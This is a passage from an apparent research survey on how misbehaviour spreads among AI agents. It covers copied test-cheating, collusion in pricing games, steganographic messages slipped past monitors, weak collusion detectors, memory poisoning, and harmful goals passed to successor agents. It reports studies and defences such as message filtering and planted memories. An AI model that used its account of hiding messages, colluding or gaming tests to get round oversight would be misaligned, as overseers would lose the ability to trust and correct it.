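| 1% | 94%, sharing only within groups of ten | 1 | 9 |
| 1% | 34%, as after an AI reviewer | 1 | 22 |
| 7% | 94% | 7 | 94 |
| 44% | 94% | 44 | 97 |

Isolation reduces cheating by the largest proportion when few agents would cheat on their own and agents readily copy one another. If 44 in 100 agents would cheat on their own, isolation only halves the number that cheat. Dividing agents into small groups provides much of the benefit of full isolation.

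Copies of one model may well find the same cheat in the same circumstances, so their chances of finding it are probably not independent. In the extreme case, either all 100 find it or none does. The average is then one cheater with or without sharing, because whenever there is a cheat to copy, every agent has already found it.

### Warnings, and models that do not copy

The calculation also leaves out the honest agents, who can use a shared channel to warn the others. In Vaid's networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% when the planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test and 30% when they stayed silent. In a smaller experiment with one cheater among six teammates, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two.

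A warning worked well only when it was posted in the team chat before anyone had accepted the cheat. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning, compared with 20% when the same cheat had no label. A note in the record, above the honest agent's code, made almost no difference. Vaid suggests that late warnings may explain why agents in a Google DeepMind research swarm reported a cheat but couldn't stop it from spreading.

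These results weaken the case for isolation but don't overturn it. When Vaid gave teams of 7 and 256 an empty record, only 2 of 314 agents (0.6%) cheated, far below 12%. Warnings undid much of the harm from sharing, but they didn't make sharing safer than isolation. Warnings would help more where many agents are already inclined to cheat, because an isolated agent never hears that the test is faulty.

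Claude Opus 5.5 is a stronger counterexample. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Isolation would have prevented nothing in those cases, and a developer who can use such a model may not need isolation for this purpose.

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) also supports the view that peers matter mainly for models whose behaviour is not already fixed. In its randomized test, 62.9% of agents cheated alongside a silent peer, 66.2% alongside a cheating one and 55.7% alongside an honest one, but the models differed widely. Two Claude models never cheated, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini nearly always did, regardless of the peer. DeepSeek cheated 78.3% of the time with a silent peer, 98.3% with a cheating one and 45.0% with an honest one. Isolating DeepSeek from an honest peer would therefore have increased its cheating more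 than isolating it from a cheating peer would have reduced it.

News about other agents can also make agents more honest outside programming. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models choose suppliers under a regulation that required certified ones, which cost nearly twice as much. When enforcement was weak, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time, but 92% of the time if it learned that a peer had been fined. News that a peer had escaped an audit lowered compliance, though the drop was statistically significant in only two models. Because news of a fine also gives information about the risk of getting caught, the models may have been responding to that risk more than conforming to their peers.

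### Copying when honest code can pass

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, tested whether cheating spreads between agents on problems they could solve honestly. They trained small models against a grader with known weaknesses until the models cheated. One learned to add a configuration file that made the testing software report failures as passes, and another to end the test run early and signal success. Fourteen other models then read three to ten of the resulting programs, written for different tasks, before writing their own. Hu and colleagues counted a program as a cheat only if it contained a known trick, passed the weak grader and failed a strict one.

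Claude Opus 4.7 used the configuration-file trick in 52% of its programs after reading three examples and in 85% after reading ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro used it in 69% to 77% of its programs, Claude Opus 5 in 15% to 17%, and GPT-5.5 in less than 1%. The early exit spread less, probably because it looks out of place in a program, while the configuration file could pass for a normal part of a test setup.

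This is almost the reverse of Vaid's ranking, in which the OpenAI models copied and the Claude model did not. The two studies used different tasks and different model versions, and Opus 5 copied far less than Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5's low rate may partly reflect skill, since a model that can solve the problem doesn't need a trick. When GPT-5.5 failed at first and got the error report back, it adopted the configuration-file trick in 14.5% of cases after three examples and 24.9% after ten. Some of the weaker models probably had low rates because they couldn't make the trick work. Results from one kind of task are not enough to call any company's models resistant.

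Hu and colleagues also worked out when a trick keeps spreading after the original cheater has left. Suppose each agent reads k passing programs by earlier agents, and a small fraction x of those programs contain the trick. The chance that an agent reads exactly one of them is about kx. Let θ be the probability that it then uses the trick successfully, and u the probability that it passes honestly if it has read only clean programs. Cheating programs then pass at a rate of about kxθ and honest ones at about u, so the next fraction of cheats is roughly kxθ/u. The trick therefore spreads if

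R = kθ/u

is greater than 1, and dies out if it is less. If agents read five programs and have a 10% chance of copying, R is about 0.6 when they solve 80% of the problems honestly and 2.5 when they solve 20%.

The experiments broadly fit this. Across all the tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the trick as it passed from agent to agent, but it often persisted on hard tasks. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the early exit became more common along the chain. Code comments justifying it also became more common and more persuasive.

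Vaid's tasks are an extreme case by this measure, because honest code could never pass and u was effectively zero. The 94% is therefore probably near the highest rate a developer would see in ordinary work, where most tests are sound. Similarly, when Hu and colleagues had an agent combine the work of four coders, one of whom had cheated, the cheating code almost never reached the final program if an honest coder had also passed.

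Several models acting as coordinators gave more work to the cheating coder than to an honest version of it, because the cheating coder had a better record of passing. This could happen even if the coders never saw one another's code. Separate reviewers blocked most of the tricks but also rejected some honest solutions.

### Self-spreading ideas and hidden associations

An agent can also try to recruit others. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead the agents who adopt them to pass them on. They refined the wording of such an idea over many generations, keeping the versions that spread best, and then planted it in one of six coding agents. A call for AI supremacy took hold among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, generally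 spread more easily.

Restricting the channels helped a lot. When the first agent could message only one colleague, who could message the rest, the ideas usually did not spread past that colleague. In another set-up, agents met in pairs and lost their context after each meeting, so an idea could survive only in their files. If each meeting passes the idea on with probability p, it tends to spread when agents meet more than 1/p others, which is more than two if p is 50%.

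Even so, Papadopoulos and colleagues judge the present threat limited. A paragraph in an agent's standing instructions that warned about self-spreading ideas protected the agent almost completely, and it still worked when they tried to develop new versions of the ideas to defeat it. The protected agent often persuaded the infected one to clean up its files, which it could not have done in isolation. The ideas also failed to spread through ordinary posts on a simulated social network, where agents were more suspicious. Anderson suggests that the defence may have been easy partly because the ideas that would really spread among agents are hard to simulate.

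In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic about instructions. They had models play games in which each player can gain at the others' expense, and misbehaviour spread between players. Repeating a model's original instructions was not enough to stop this and often made it worse, while occasional reminders of the model's initial traits worked better. The two results may be compatible, because a self-spreading message is fairly easy to recognize once an agent knows to look for it, but a selfish move in a game contains no such message. In Vaid's experiments, too, every agent's instructions included the rule against cheating, and what helped was a specific warning about the faulty test.

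*Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes an effect that would be harder to write a warning for. Language models can associate things that have no obvious connection. A preference for the number 613 made one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. Weckbecker and colleagues told the first agent in a chain of six to love a number linked to an animal in this way, and to spread that love down the chain. They discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal.

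The first agent then named the lion about 20 times as often, on average, as after conversations about random numbers, and the sixth about twice as often. By the sixth agent, the effect was statistically significant for only three of the ten animals tested. Numbers chosen to make the model less truthful had a much smaller effect. Along a chain of three agents, accuracy on a test of common misconceptions differed by only 1.3 to 1.8 percentage points between the numbers that made the model most truthful and those that made it least truthful.

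Weckbecker and colleagues and Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore disagree more about how to defend against the danger than about how large it is today. A monitor can search for calls to AI supremacy, but the number 613 contains nothing suspicious for it to flag. Isolation would block both. Using different models should also help against hidden associations, since the link between a number and an animal is specific to each model. The evidence so far comes from two small models in artificial conversations, and the effect weakens as it passes from agent to agent. On its own, this evidence gives little reason to separate agents that need to work together.

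### When the bad influence leaves

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers introduced the bad behaviour themselves. The experiments therefore don't measure how often it would arise in ordinary use, but the researchers can remove the source and see how much of the behaviour remains.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, did this with opinions. They repeatedly told one of 50 agents what all the others thought and asked it to choose between two views. Let m be the balance of opinion, from −1 if everyone holds the second view to 1 if everyone holds the first. The probability that an agent chose the first view was close to

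P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1},

where β measures how strongly agents follow the majority and h their own preference for the first view. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. If β is large enough and h small enough, a group can stay on the side that its members would not choose if they started evenly divided.

In one run, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that never changed their position to a group of 50. The original 50 adopted a view about gender that they would normally have rejected, and they kept it after the 35 were removed. On energy policy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect on the group's preference for renewables. De Marzo and colleagues warn about small numbers of manipulators, but the 35 agents in the gender run made up about 41% of the group.

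*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports that an established belief is harder to dislodge than it would have been to prevent. It is less clear whether cheating persists in the same way, since Vaid's planted cheater stayed until the end. If it does, removing the agent that started the cheating will not be enough to stop it while the others can still read one another's work.

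## Experiments in which channels are closed or filtered

If bad behaviour can outlast the agent that started it, a developer may want to close the channels between the remaining agents. Researchers have tested how much agents still coordinate when they cannot talk openly, and how far a developer can filter their messages before they stop being useful to one another.

### Prices as a channel

In August 2026, Anthropic reported on a pricing game in which three to eight agents competed as sellers. They all paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximize its own profit. In the textbook version of this game, buyers go to the cheapest seller, so competition drives the price down to cost.

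When Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, one of them argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents read one another's prices on a public listings board and matched them to the penny.

This shows that sellers can coordinate with very little information, though not that fully isolated agents would collude, because the board was a channel. If every rival sees a price cut and matches it immediately, the cut wins few extra customers, so sellers have little reason to make one. Equal prices can also result from honest competition, so how far prices stay above cost is a better sign of collusion.

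Hiding the board would prevent the matching, but buyers need to see prices somewhere. A developer could instead leave prices public and penalize high ones. Idowu and colleagues describe simulations in which simple pricing programs learned to collude until the experimenters penalized any program that charged more than the market average. Collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew, presumably because any seller that raised its price first was penalized. Those programs learned by trial and error, and language models, which have already been trained on text about cartels, might respond differently.

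### How often separate copies choose alike

Agents can also act alike without reading anything from one another. In the game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents named their branch "mvp-game-loop", though a few may have picked up the name from others, since the agents generally shared a forum and a code repository. A writing workshop provides cleaner evidence. Anthropic gave the agents no guidance on subject matter, yet in several separate runs some of them titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

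Even moderate similarity makes agreement much more likely. Suppose each of five isolated agents has a 60% chance of picking the same favourite option, as the branch names suggest. All five pick it with probability 0.6^5, or about 8%. If they chose at random among 20 equally likely options, the other four would match the first with probability (1/20)^4, or about six in a million.

Often it is enough for some of the agents to agree:

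| Agents out of five that choose alike | One option has a 60% chance (agreement on that option) | 20 equally likely options |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least two | 91% | 42% |
| At least three | 68% | 2.3% |
| At least four | 34% | 0.06% |
| All five | 8% | 0.0006% |

Suppose the furniture company accepts code changes by a majority vote of five reviewing agents, and each has a 60% chance of overlooking a certain flaw. The flaw then gets through about two times in three. Isolating the reviewers cannot lower this figure, because it already assumes they have no contact.

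Agents that reason alike can do damage even when nobody intends it. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other means of coordinating. They flooded it with automatic requests, and in one run the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) explains why such agents are bad at sharing resources. If N agents share a resource with room for C of them, and each independently decides to use it with probability C/N, demand usually stays close to capacity. With ten agents and room for five, between four and six use the resource about two-thirds of the time, but if all ten always make the same decision, either none or all of them use it.

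### Similarity and deliberate coordination

Researchers can distinguish similarity from deliberate coordination by changing what agents gain by agreeing and seeing whether they agree more often. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) did this with more than 20 models in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, a study of focal points. These are options that stand out so much that people who cannot communicate expect one another to choose them. For example, people who have to name the same number between 1 and 100 often choose 1, 50 or 100.

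The models answered multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Sometimes the instruction was just to pick an option, and sometimes it was to pick the same option as an unseen partner. If m_j of n participants choose option j, the chance that two random participants agree is

Σ m_j(m_j − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

Aharon and colleagues multiply the rate at which two participants agree by the number of options, so a score of about 1 means that participants agree no more often than if they chose at random. With five options, a score of 2 means that two participants agree 40% of the time. The model scores below are based on pooled answers from related models.

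| Questions and instruction | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amsterdam, pick any option | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, match a partner | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick any option | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, match a partner | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People hardly agreed until they were told to match a partner, which raised their scores by 0.7 to 1.0. The models agreed from the start, and the same instruction raised their scores by only 0.15 to 0.3, so most of their agreement came from being similar to one another. More reasoning didn't help them coordinate. One model often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option on a list that the researchers had shuffled.

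This suggests that showing each isolated agent its options in a different order would be an easy precaution. Shared instructions can make agents' choices more alike. One question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. When the instructions recommended the option most unlike the rest, the models almost always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States.

More recent models seem better at deliberate coordination. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, told instances of 13 models that they were playing against copies of themselves. The instances played a single round, without messages or memory, and had instructions to maximize their own reward. The benchmark was the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing its own choice alone. If N is the players' combined payoff at the equilibrium (the worst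 one, if there are several), O the best possible combined payoff and a what they achieved, the score for doing at least as well as the equilibrium is

s = (a − N) / (O − N).

A score of 0 therefore means the equilibrium and 1 the best joint result. Worse results get negative scores, down to −1.

Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint result in five of seven types of two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of Vaid's cheating experiments, scored between 0.86 and 1 in four types but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the other three, including the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

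The earlier example of two instances that can report each other for cheating is a game of this kind. Their combined payoff is 6 if both stay quiet, 4 if one reports and 2 if both do. If each stays quiet with probability q, their expected combined payoff is 2 + 4q, so s equals q. A score of about 0.5 would mean that each instance protects the other about half the time by staying quiet, without exchanging messages.

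That figure is worrying for anyone who relies on isolated copies to report one another, but the experiment doesn't show why the models cooperated. Sinishaw and colleagues had no comparison group that believed it was playing against a different model, so some of the cooperation may have come from a general tendency to cooperate with any player. The games also gave the models a complete table of payoffs, which agents doing real work rarely have.

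Identical copies should find it harder to carry out plans that require them to do different things. Several open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, scored below −0.5 when the two players had to choose differently, because both kept making the same choice. GPT-5.6 Luna still scored at least 0.86 in those games. In games with two teams of two or three agents and three possible actions, almost every open-weight model did worse than the equilibrium. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two frontier models out of the team games because of the cost, so it is unclear whether larger groups of strong models would also fail.

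### Hidden messages in permitted text

If a developer leaves a channel open and reads the traffic, agents can hide one message inside another, as Simmons's prisoners could. Language models already have some of this ability. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that in the tests mentioned earlier, models passed secrets past an equally capable overseer, and larger models did better. Mathew, Matthews and colleagues showed in *Hidden in Plain Text* that the behaviour can arise as a side effect of training. In the preliminary experiments of *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models*, most hidden messages went undetected. *StegoBench* reports that training can teach models some of 18 known methods. According to *Who Else Is In?* (2026), some frontier models can find a willing partner on a monitored channel substantially more often than chance.

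Detection of collusion is still weak. Some monitors examine agents' internal states rather than their messages. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) points out that such a monitor can score well just by detecting that an agent was told to collude, whether or not the agent obeys. When agents got identical prompts and could choose whether to collude, a monitor set to a 1% false-positive rate caught 45% of attempts. If one conversation in a thousand were collusive, only about 4% of that monitor's alarms would be correct.

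Cachin's test requires knowing what innocent messages look like. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) proposes avoiding this requirement by looking at what readers do with a message. If a message helps one agent make better decisions but is much less useful to a reader who cannot decode it, it probably contains something hidden. The method requires a suitable pair of readers to compare.

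### Rewriting and fixed formats

The alternative to detection is to alter every message, as the wartime censors did. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports a test of paraphrasing in ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together. The agents made ten attempts at each of five small programs. Without paraphrasing, 15 of the 50 attempts succeeded fully and 16 failed. When a model paraphrased each message without seeing its context, 4 succeeded and 30 failed. When the model also saw the context, 3 succeeded and 33 failed. Paraphrasing still left some capacity for hidden messages.

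In *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents*, Tailor (2026) used small open-weight models to compare paraphrasing with other treatments. A decoding program tried to recover a secret from the agents' messages. The program's gain is the number of percentage points by which it beat the best blind guess.

| Treatment of messages | Decoder's gain over guessing | Usefulness (0 to 1) | Tasks exactly right |
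| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.5 points | 0.705 | 62.5% |
| Auditing without blocking | 31.5 points | 0.705 | 62.5% |
| Paraphrasing | 24.1 points | 0.704 | 59.7% |
| An overseer that can reject messages | 0 points | 0.806 | 68.8% |
| Fixed format | 0 points | 0.900 | 83.3% |

Paraphrasing did much less harm to the agents' work here than in ChatDev, where the agents were building programs, but it also removed less than a quarter of the decoder's gain. The fixed format did best on every measure. Correct structure counts towards the usefulness score, which favours a fixed format, but the agents also got more tasks right with it.

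A gain of zero means only that the decoders Tailor tried found nothing. A fixed format, like rewriting, leaves the agent any choices that affect a message's meaning. If M messages would be acceptable, the agent can convey log2 M bits by picking one. Choosing among four acceptable plans conveys two bits, so 256 such messages could carry a 512-bit encryption key. In Tailor's tests with open-weight models, the decoder beat guessing by about 35 points on planning and negotiation tasks, where agents have many acceptable choices, and by only 2 points on summaries.

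Tailor's remedy is to take the remaining choice away from the agent. When several messages are acceptable, a public random number that anyone can check determines which one the agent sends. But the agent can then no longer use its judgement. If the checkout agent has a good reason to prefer one of two acceptable designs, and the format has no field for that reason, the company may get the worse design.

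Tailor's strictest system also requires a cryptographic proof that each message followed the rules. A typical turn then takes 27.5 seconds, so a hundred messages in sequence would take about 46 minutes. Requiring a proof only about every sixth turn reduces the delay on the other turns to less than a millisecond, while every message still goes through the faster checks.

### Removing free text

Many structured formats do little to prevent hidden messages because they leave room for ordinary prose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, recommends a message format with fixed fields for the sender, the recipient and the type of message. These fields help software deliver messages, but the content is free text and another field accepts almost any data.

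Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) tested a much stricter format in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*. In their experiments, a personal assistant did tasks such as booking a trip through an outside agent that might try to manipulate it. A language model first converted the outside agent's message into fields such as price per night and room type. An ordinary program then checked every value and deleted anything the format didn't allow. Names cannot come from a fixed list, so the program replaced them with labels such as "hotel_3", and an instruction hidden in a hotel's name would not reach the assistant.

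With GPT-5 as the assistant in the travel tests, this conversion reduced the success rate of manipulation attacks from 55% to 1%. The assistant completed about as much of each task as before, and its plans got slightly better ratings. The success rate of attempts to extract private information fell from 89% to 21%. Adding a second filter, which made the user's data less specific before the assistant received it, reduced that to 8%. Using both filters lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's coverage of the required tasks from about 90% to 87%.

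These tests had an honest assistant at one end. Two agents that both wanted to communicate secretly could still encode messages in the values themselves. A price field with 100 believable values can carry up to 6.6 bits, and the program cannot check which value is true.

Abdelnabi and colleagues consider such a format feasible only in a specific domain, and their own needed 112 to 217 fields for each of three domains. The furniture company's agents could probably report progress this way, with fields for the task, the file and the test result. But they also have to exchange code, which doesn't fit into a list of approved values, and an unexpected problem may have no field. An honest agent then couldn't give the kind of specific warning about a faulty test that reduced cheating in Vaid's networks.

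A compromise is to use strict formats only for the most sensitive exchanges. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) proposes formally specified message rules for each high-value task. Designers could then check in advance whether the exchange can stall or lead to a forbidden result. Less critical conversations could keep some free text, with filters against manipulation.

### Different models at each end

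Using different models for the sender and the receiver does not change the wording of messages, so honest agents lose no content, but it can make hidden messages much harder to read. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same 158 texts with hidden messages, nearly all written by Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini recovered 157 of the messages, GPT-5.4 mini recovered 19, and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one.

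However, much of this protection disappeared once the reader had better instructions. On another set of 72 texts, guidance on how to extract the messages raised Claude Haiku's successes from 5 to 57 and GPT-5.4 mini's from 16 to 30. Using different models is therefore a weaker barrier if the agents can pass each other such guidance, for instance through a shared memory store.

Mixing models should also reduce accidental agreement, since Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family agree more. But the company may have to give some work to a weaker model, and monitoring can become less accurate. *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) describes a collusion detector for simulated auctions, scored by how often it ranks a collusive case as more suspicious than an innocent one. It scored 99.3% when all the bidders ran on the same model and 85.4% when they ran on different ones. The detector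 looks partly for unusual internal activity, which is probably easier to recognize when the agents are otherwise alike.

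## Studies of memory that lasts between sessions

If agents have persistent memory, an earlier agent can influence a later one even when the later one works alone. Filtering messages between agents that run at the same time does not affect what they leave in memory for later agents.

### How agent memory works

At the start of a session, software looks in the memory store for anything relevant to the request and puts it into the agent's context. The agent then does its work, and during or after the session something from it goes into the store. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe this cycle with two equations. If M(t) is the memory after session t, then

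context from memory(t) = R(M(t − 1), request(t))

M(t) = U(M(t − 1), session(t)),

where R is the retrieval method and U is whatever the system does to update its memory. Since each M is built on the one before, something from session 1 can reach session 60. Memory is therefore a channel from an instance to its successors.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways that notes get into an agent's memory store. Someone may tell the agent to remember something. The agent may have standing instructions to save whatever seems useful. Software may have the model summarize a session that has ended or grown too long. The agent may also turn a finished task into a procedure for next time. In some products, a separate model reads the conversation and selects what to keep.

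The memory store can hold facts, records of past attempts, and procedures. Dash and colleagues consider procedures the most dangerous to corrupt, because an agent carries them out step by step.

Agents also differ in when and how they retrieve memories. Of the two agents that Dash and colleagues tested, HERMES loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when it decides to. Many systems search by meaning. They convert each note and the request into lists of numbers, and return the notes whose numbers are closest to the request's. Such a system would return a note about long passwords when an agent works on the login page, but rarely when an agent resizes a photograph.

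The developer can divide the store so that only one user's later sessions can read a note, or let every agent in the company read it, including agents that run on other models.

### Poisoned memory

Memory poisoning means getting false information or harmful instructions into an agent's memory, usually through a web page, email or document that the agent reads during ordinary work. The attacker may need to get the text in only once, whereas an agent without memory is affected only when the text is in its context.

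The poison works only if the system stores it, a later session retrieves it, and the agent acts on it. Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 test cases on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, using the same model in both. OpenClaw stored the poison in 34% of cases, and 17% of the stored items influenced a later session. For HERMES, the figures were 67% and 65%. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. HERMES saves more freely and loads its memory automatically, which also makes it more useful on long projects.

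Other experiments found higher rates. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, sent misleading emails and calendar invitations to office assistants with five memory designs. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, hid instructions in documents and used an automated search to find wording that worked. Yang and colleagues added harmful text to a single tool result and then let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks.

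| Experiment | Poison stored | Effect in later sessions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dash and colleagues, OpenClaw | 34% | About 5% of attempts |
| Dash and colleagues, HERMES | 67% | About 43% of attempts |
| Torres and colleagues, average | 98% | About 60% |
| Pulipaka and colleagues, altered beliefs or preferences | 64% to almost 100% | 41–74% on related requests |
| Pulipaka and colleagues, harmful actions | 7–97% | 3–66% on related requests |
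| Yang and colleagues, unrefined text | 61–99% | 15–46% of runs, at least once |

The rows are not a ranking, because the ranges cover different models or memory systems and the experiments count success differently. In the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, the overall attack success rate was at most 5% when the later request was unrelated to the poison.

Yang and colleagues followed some runs for up to 60 sessions. In four of the five memory systems, the poison affected fewer tasks over time. In the fifth, Letta, it still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later, probably because Letta keeps some of its memory in every context.

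The poison can have less effect when the memory also holds other notes. When the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, the poison affected no later tasks in Letta and about 5% in Memora, the worst case. But the chance that it takes effect at least once grows with use. Memora's runs averaged about 21 later tasks, and the poison took effect at least once in 45% of those runs.

Poison can also multiply inside the store. An agent that acts on a bad note may record what it did, which creates a second bad note. Depending on the system, 18% to 40% of the sessions that retrieved unrefined poison retrieved at least one entry that a later session had written or rewritten. Deleting the original note would not have cleaned those stores. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result for procedures. Removing only the harmful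 procedures restored little of the agent's lost performance, but removing every procedure derived from them as well restored more.

### Errors that build up without an attacker

Memory can make an agent less safe even without an attack. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) simulated assistants in a medical practice and a university registrar's office, each with about 4,000 routine interactions. After every 200 interactions, they froze the memory and gave the assistant the same 40 requests. They attributed an unsafe answer to memory only if the same model answered safely without memory and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored item.

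Unsafe answers generally became more common as memory grew. They reached 30–50% in systems that searched widely through old material, but stayed at about 10–20% in a system that kept only recent items. Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose requests on which at least one system had already failed, so these rates do not represent everyday use. Rates were lower with randomly chosen requests but still rose as memory grew.

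Some of the errors came from combining true facts. In one example, an assistant processed two emails about severance pay, one giving an employee £15,000 and the other giving another £25,000. It stored a summary with the range and later told a third employee to expect £20,000, which nobody had authorized.

When an agent summarizes its notes repeatedly, they can move further from the facts each time, which *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) calls semantic drift. Lin and colleagues cite tests in which an agent's notes stated a user's claim more confidently than the user had. Even accurate notes can do harm when an agent applies them to the wrong task. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories of preferences, such as a wish to save money, and then tasks to which the preferences did not apply. In scenarios refined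 to provoke the problem, the models chose worse tool settings at rates of 38–83%, against 5–12% with neutral memories. At the furniture company, a note about cutting costs might lead the checkout agent to weaken a fraud check.

Separating the ten agents from one another would not prevent any of this, since an agent can drift on its own notes.

### Goals that agents leave for their successors

An agent might also deliberately use memory to get a later agent to do something the first agent cannot. In Vaid's experiments, cheating largely failed to carry over through written notes, but those agents had no reason to recruit a successor. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a harmful goal, or values that might lead to one, in a session where it lacked the means to act. They then started a second agent with ordinary instructions, an unrelated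 task, the first agent's memory, and the means to carry out the goal.

Across 20 scenarios and 11 models, the second agent carried out the harmful action in 58% of runs when the first agent's instructions stated the goal, and in 18% when they described only that agent's values. Goals could survive 100 sessions of unrelated work, and weaker models could pass them to more capable ones.

These results show that well-behaved successors will often follow notes that pass on bad goals, but they do not show that agents in ordinary use write such notes. Das and colleagues induced the bad goals, and some of the explicit instructions suggested saving them for later sessions. In a control test without the harmful goal, nothing spread.

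### Planted memories as a defence

Developers can use the same mechanism to protect agents. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (February 2025), Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues simulated a research laboratory run by seven agents with different roles. After work began, they sent one agent a malicious instruction and watched whether it spread until an agent carried out the harmful act. They ran 36 simulations for each combination of defence and model, using five OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o.

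Two of the defences were general safety instructions. The other two were "vaccines", false memories in which the agent had already dealt safely with a malicious request of a different kind. One defence of each type encouraged only refusal, and the other also encouraged the agent to warn its colleagues. A separate test measured how often agents still accepted harmless but unusual requests.

| Defence | Runs without the harmful outcome | Harmless requests accepted |
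| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Instruction to be wary | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Instruction to be wary and warn others | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Planted memory of refusing | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Planted memory of refusing and warning others | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Peigné and colleagues conclude that defences tend to reduce collaboration, but in their figures only the safety instructions did so, not the planted memories. They measured collaboration by willingness to accept odd requests, which is only a rough indication of how well agents work together. Results also differed by model. GPT-4o mini avoided the harmful outcome in half the runs with or without a memory of simply refusing, but in 86% of runs with a memory of warning others. All five models are now old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones.

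For this defence, a developer can put the same planted memory into every new context. Agents then benefit from an example without writing to a common store, which would open a channel between them.

### Which memory policy closes which route

Developers can restrict memory in several ways, and can combine them.

| Policy | Route it closes | What can still get through | What users lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
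| No memory | Stored notes from earlier agents | Messages left in files and finished work | Continuity between sessions |
| Separate memory per user or task | Notes that cross from one user or task to another | Bad notes within the same partition | Lessons learned elsewhere |
| Read-only memory | New notes by agents | Errors already in the store | Learning from new work until a person updates the store |
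| Reviewed memory | Notes that the reviewer rejects | Harmful notes that look ordinary | Some useful notes, and time |
| Expiry dates | Old notes | Recent notes, and fresh copies of old ones | Old information that is still correct |

Removing memory has the clearest drawback. After Yang and colleagues loaded about 50 past conversations into each memory system, agents correctly answered 64–77% of questions about those conversations. Without a record of them, an agent could do little more than guess. Few of these security experiments measure how much memory improves ordinary work. Lin and colleagues recommend testing this by giving an agent the same tasks and tools with its memory on and off.

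Even without a memory tool, an agent can pass information to later agents. Das and colleagues tested this on 156 pairings of scenario and model. Harmful goals passed to the second agent in 71% of runs with memory. They still passed in 11% of runs without it, because the first agent often wrote its goal in a file instead. OpenAI's agents likewise used shared infrastructure as an external memory in the summer of 2026. A developer who wants no memory between sessions therefore has to reset the files too.

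*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that poisoned notes spread more readily when agents share a memory than when each has its own. Dividing memory by user also protects privacy. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents with a pooled store disclosed one user's information to another, and partitioning the store prevented this. Dividing memory by type of task probably helps less against poisoning, since Yang and colleagues found that most of the harm occurred in the type of task the attacker had targeted.

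Strict partitions prevent one user's agent from learning from another's mistakes. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) proposes a compromise that shares reusable experience between users but keeps personal preferences separate. The shared part would still need checking, because a method for cheating on a test could pass as reusable experience. Amazon Web Services (AWS) accepts shared partitions, such as one for product information, if the developer creates them on purpose and gives each agent access only to those it needs.

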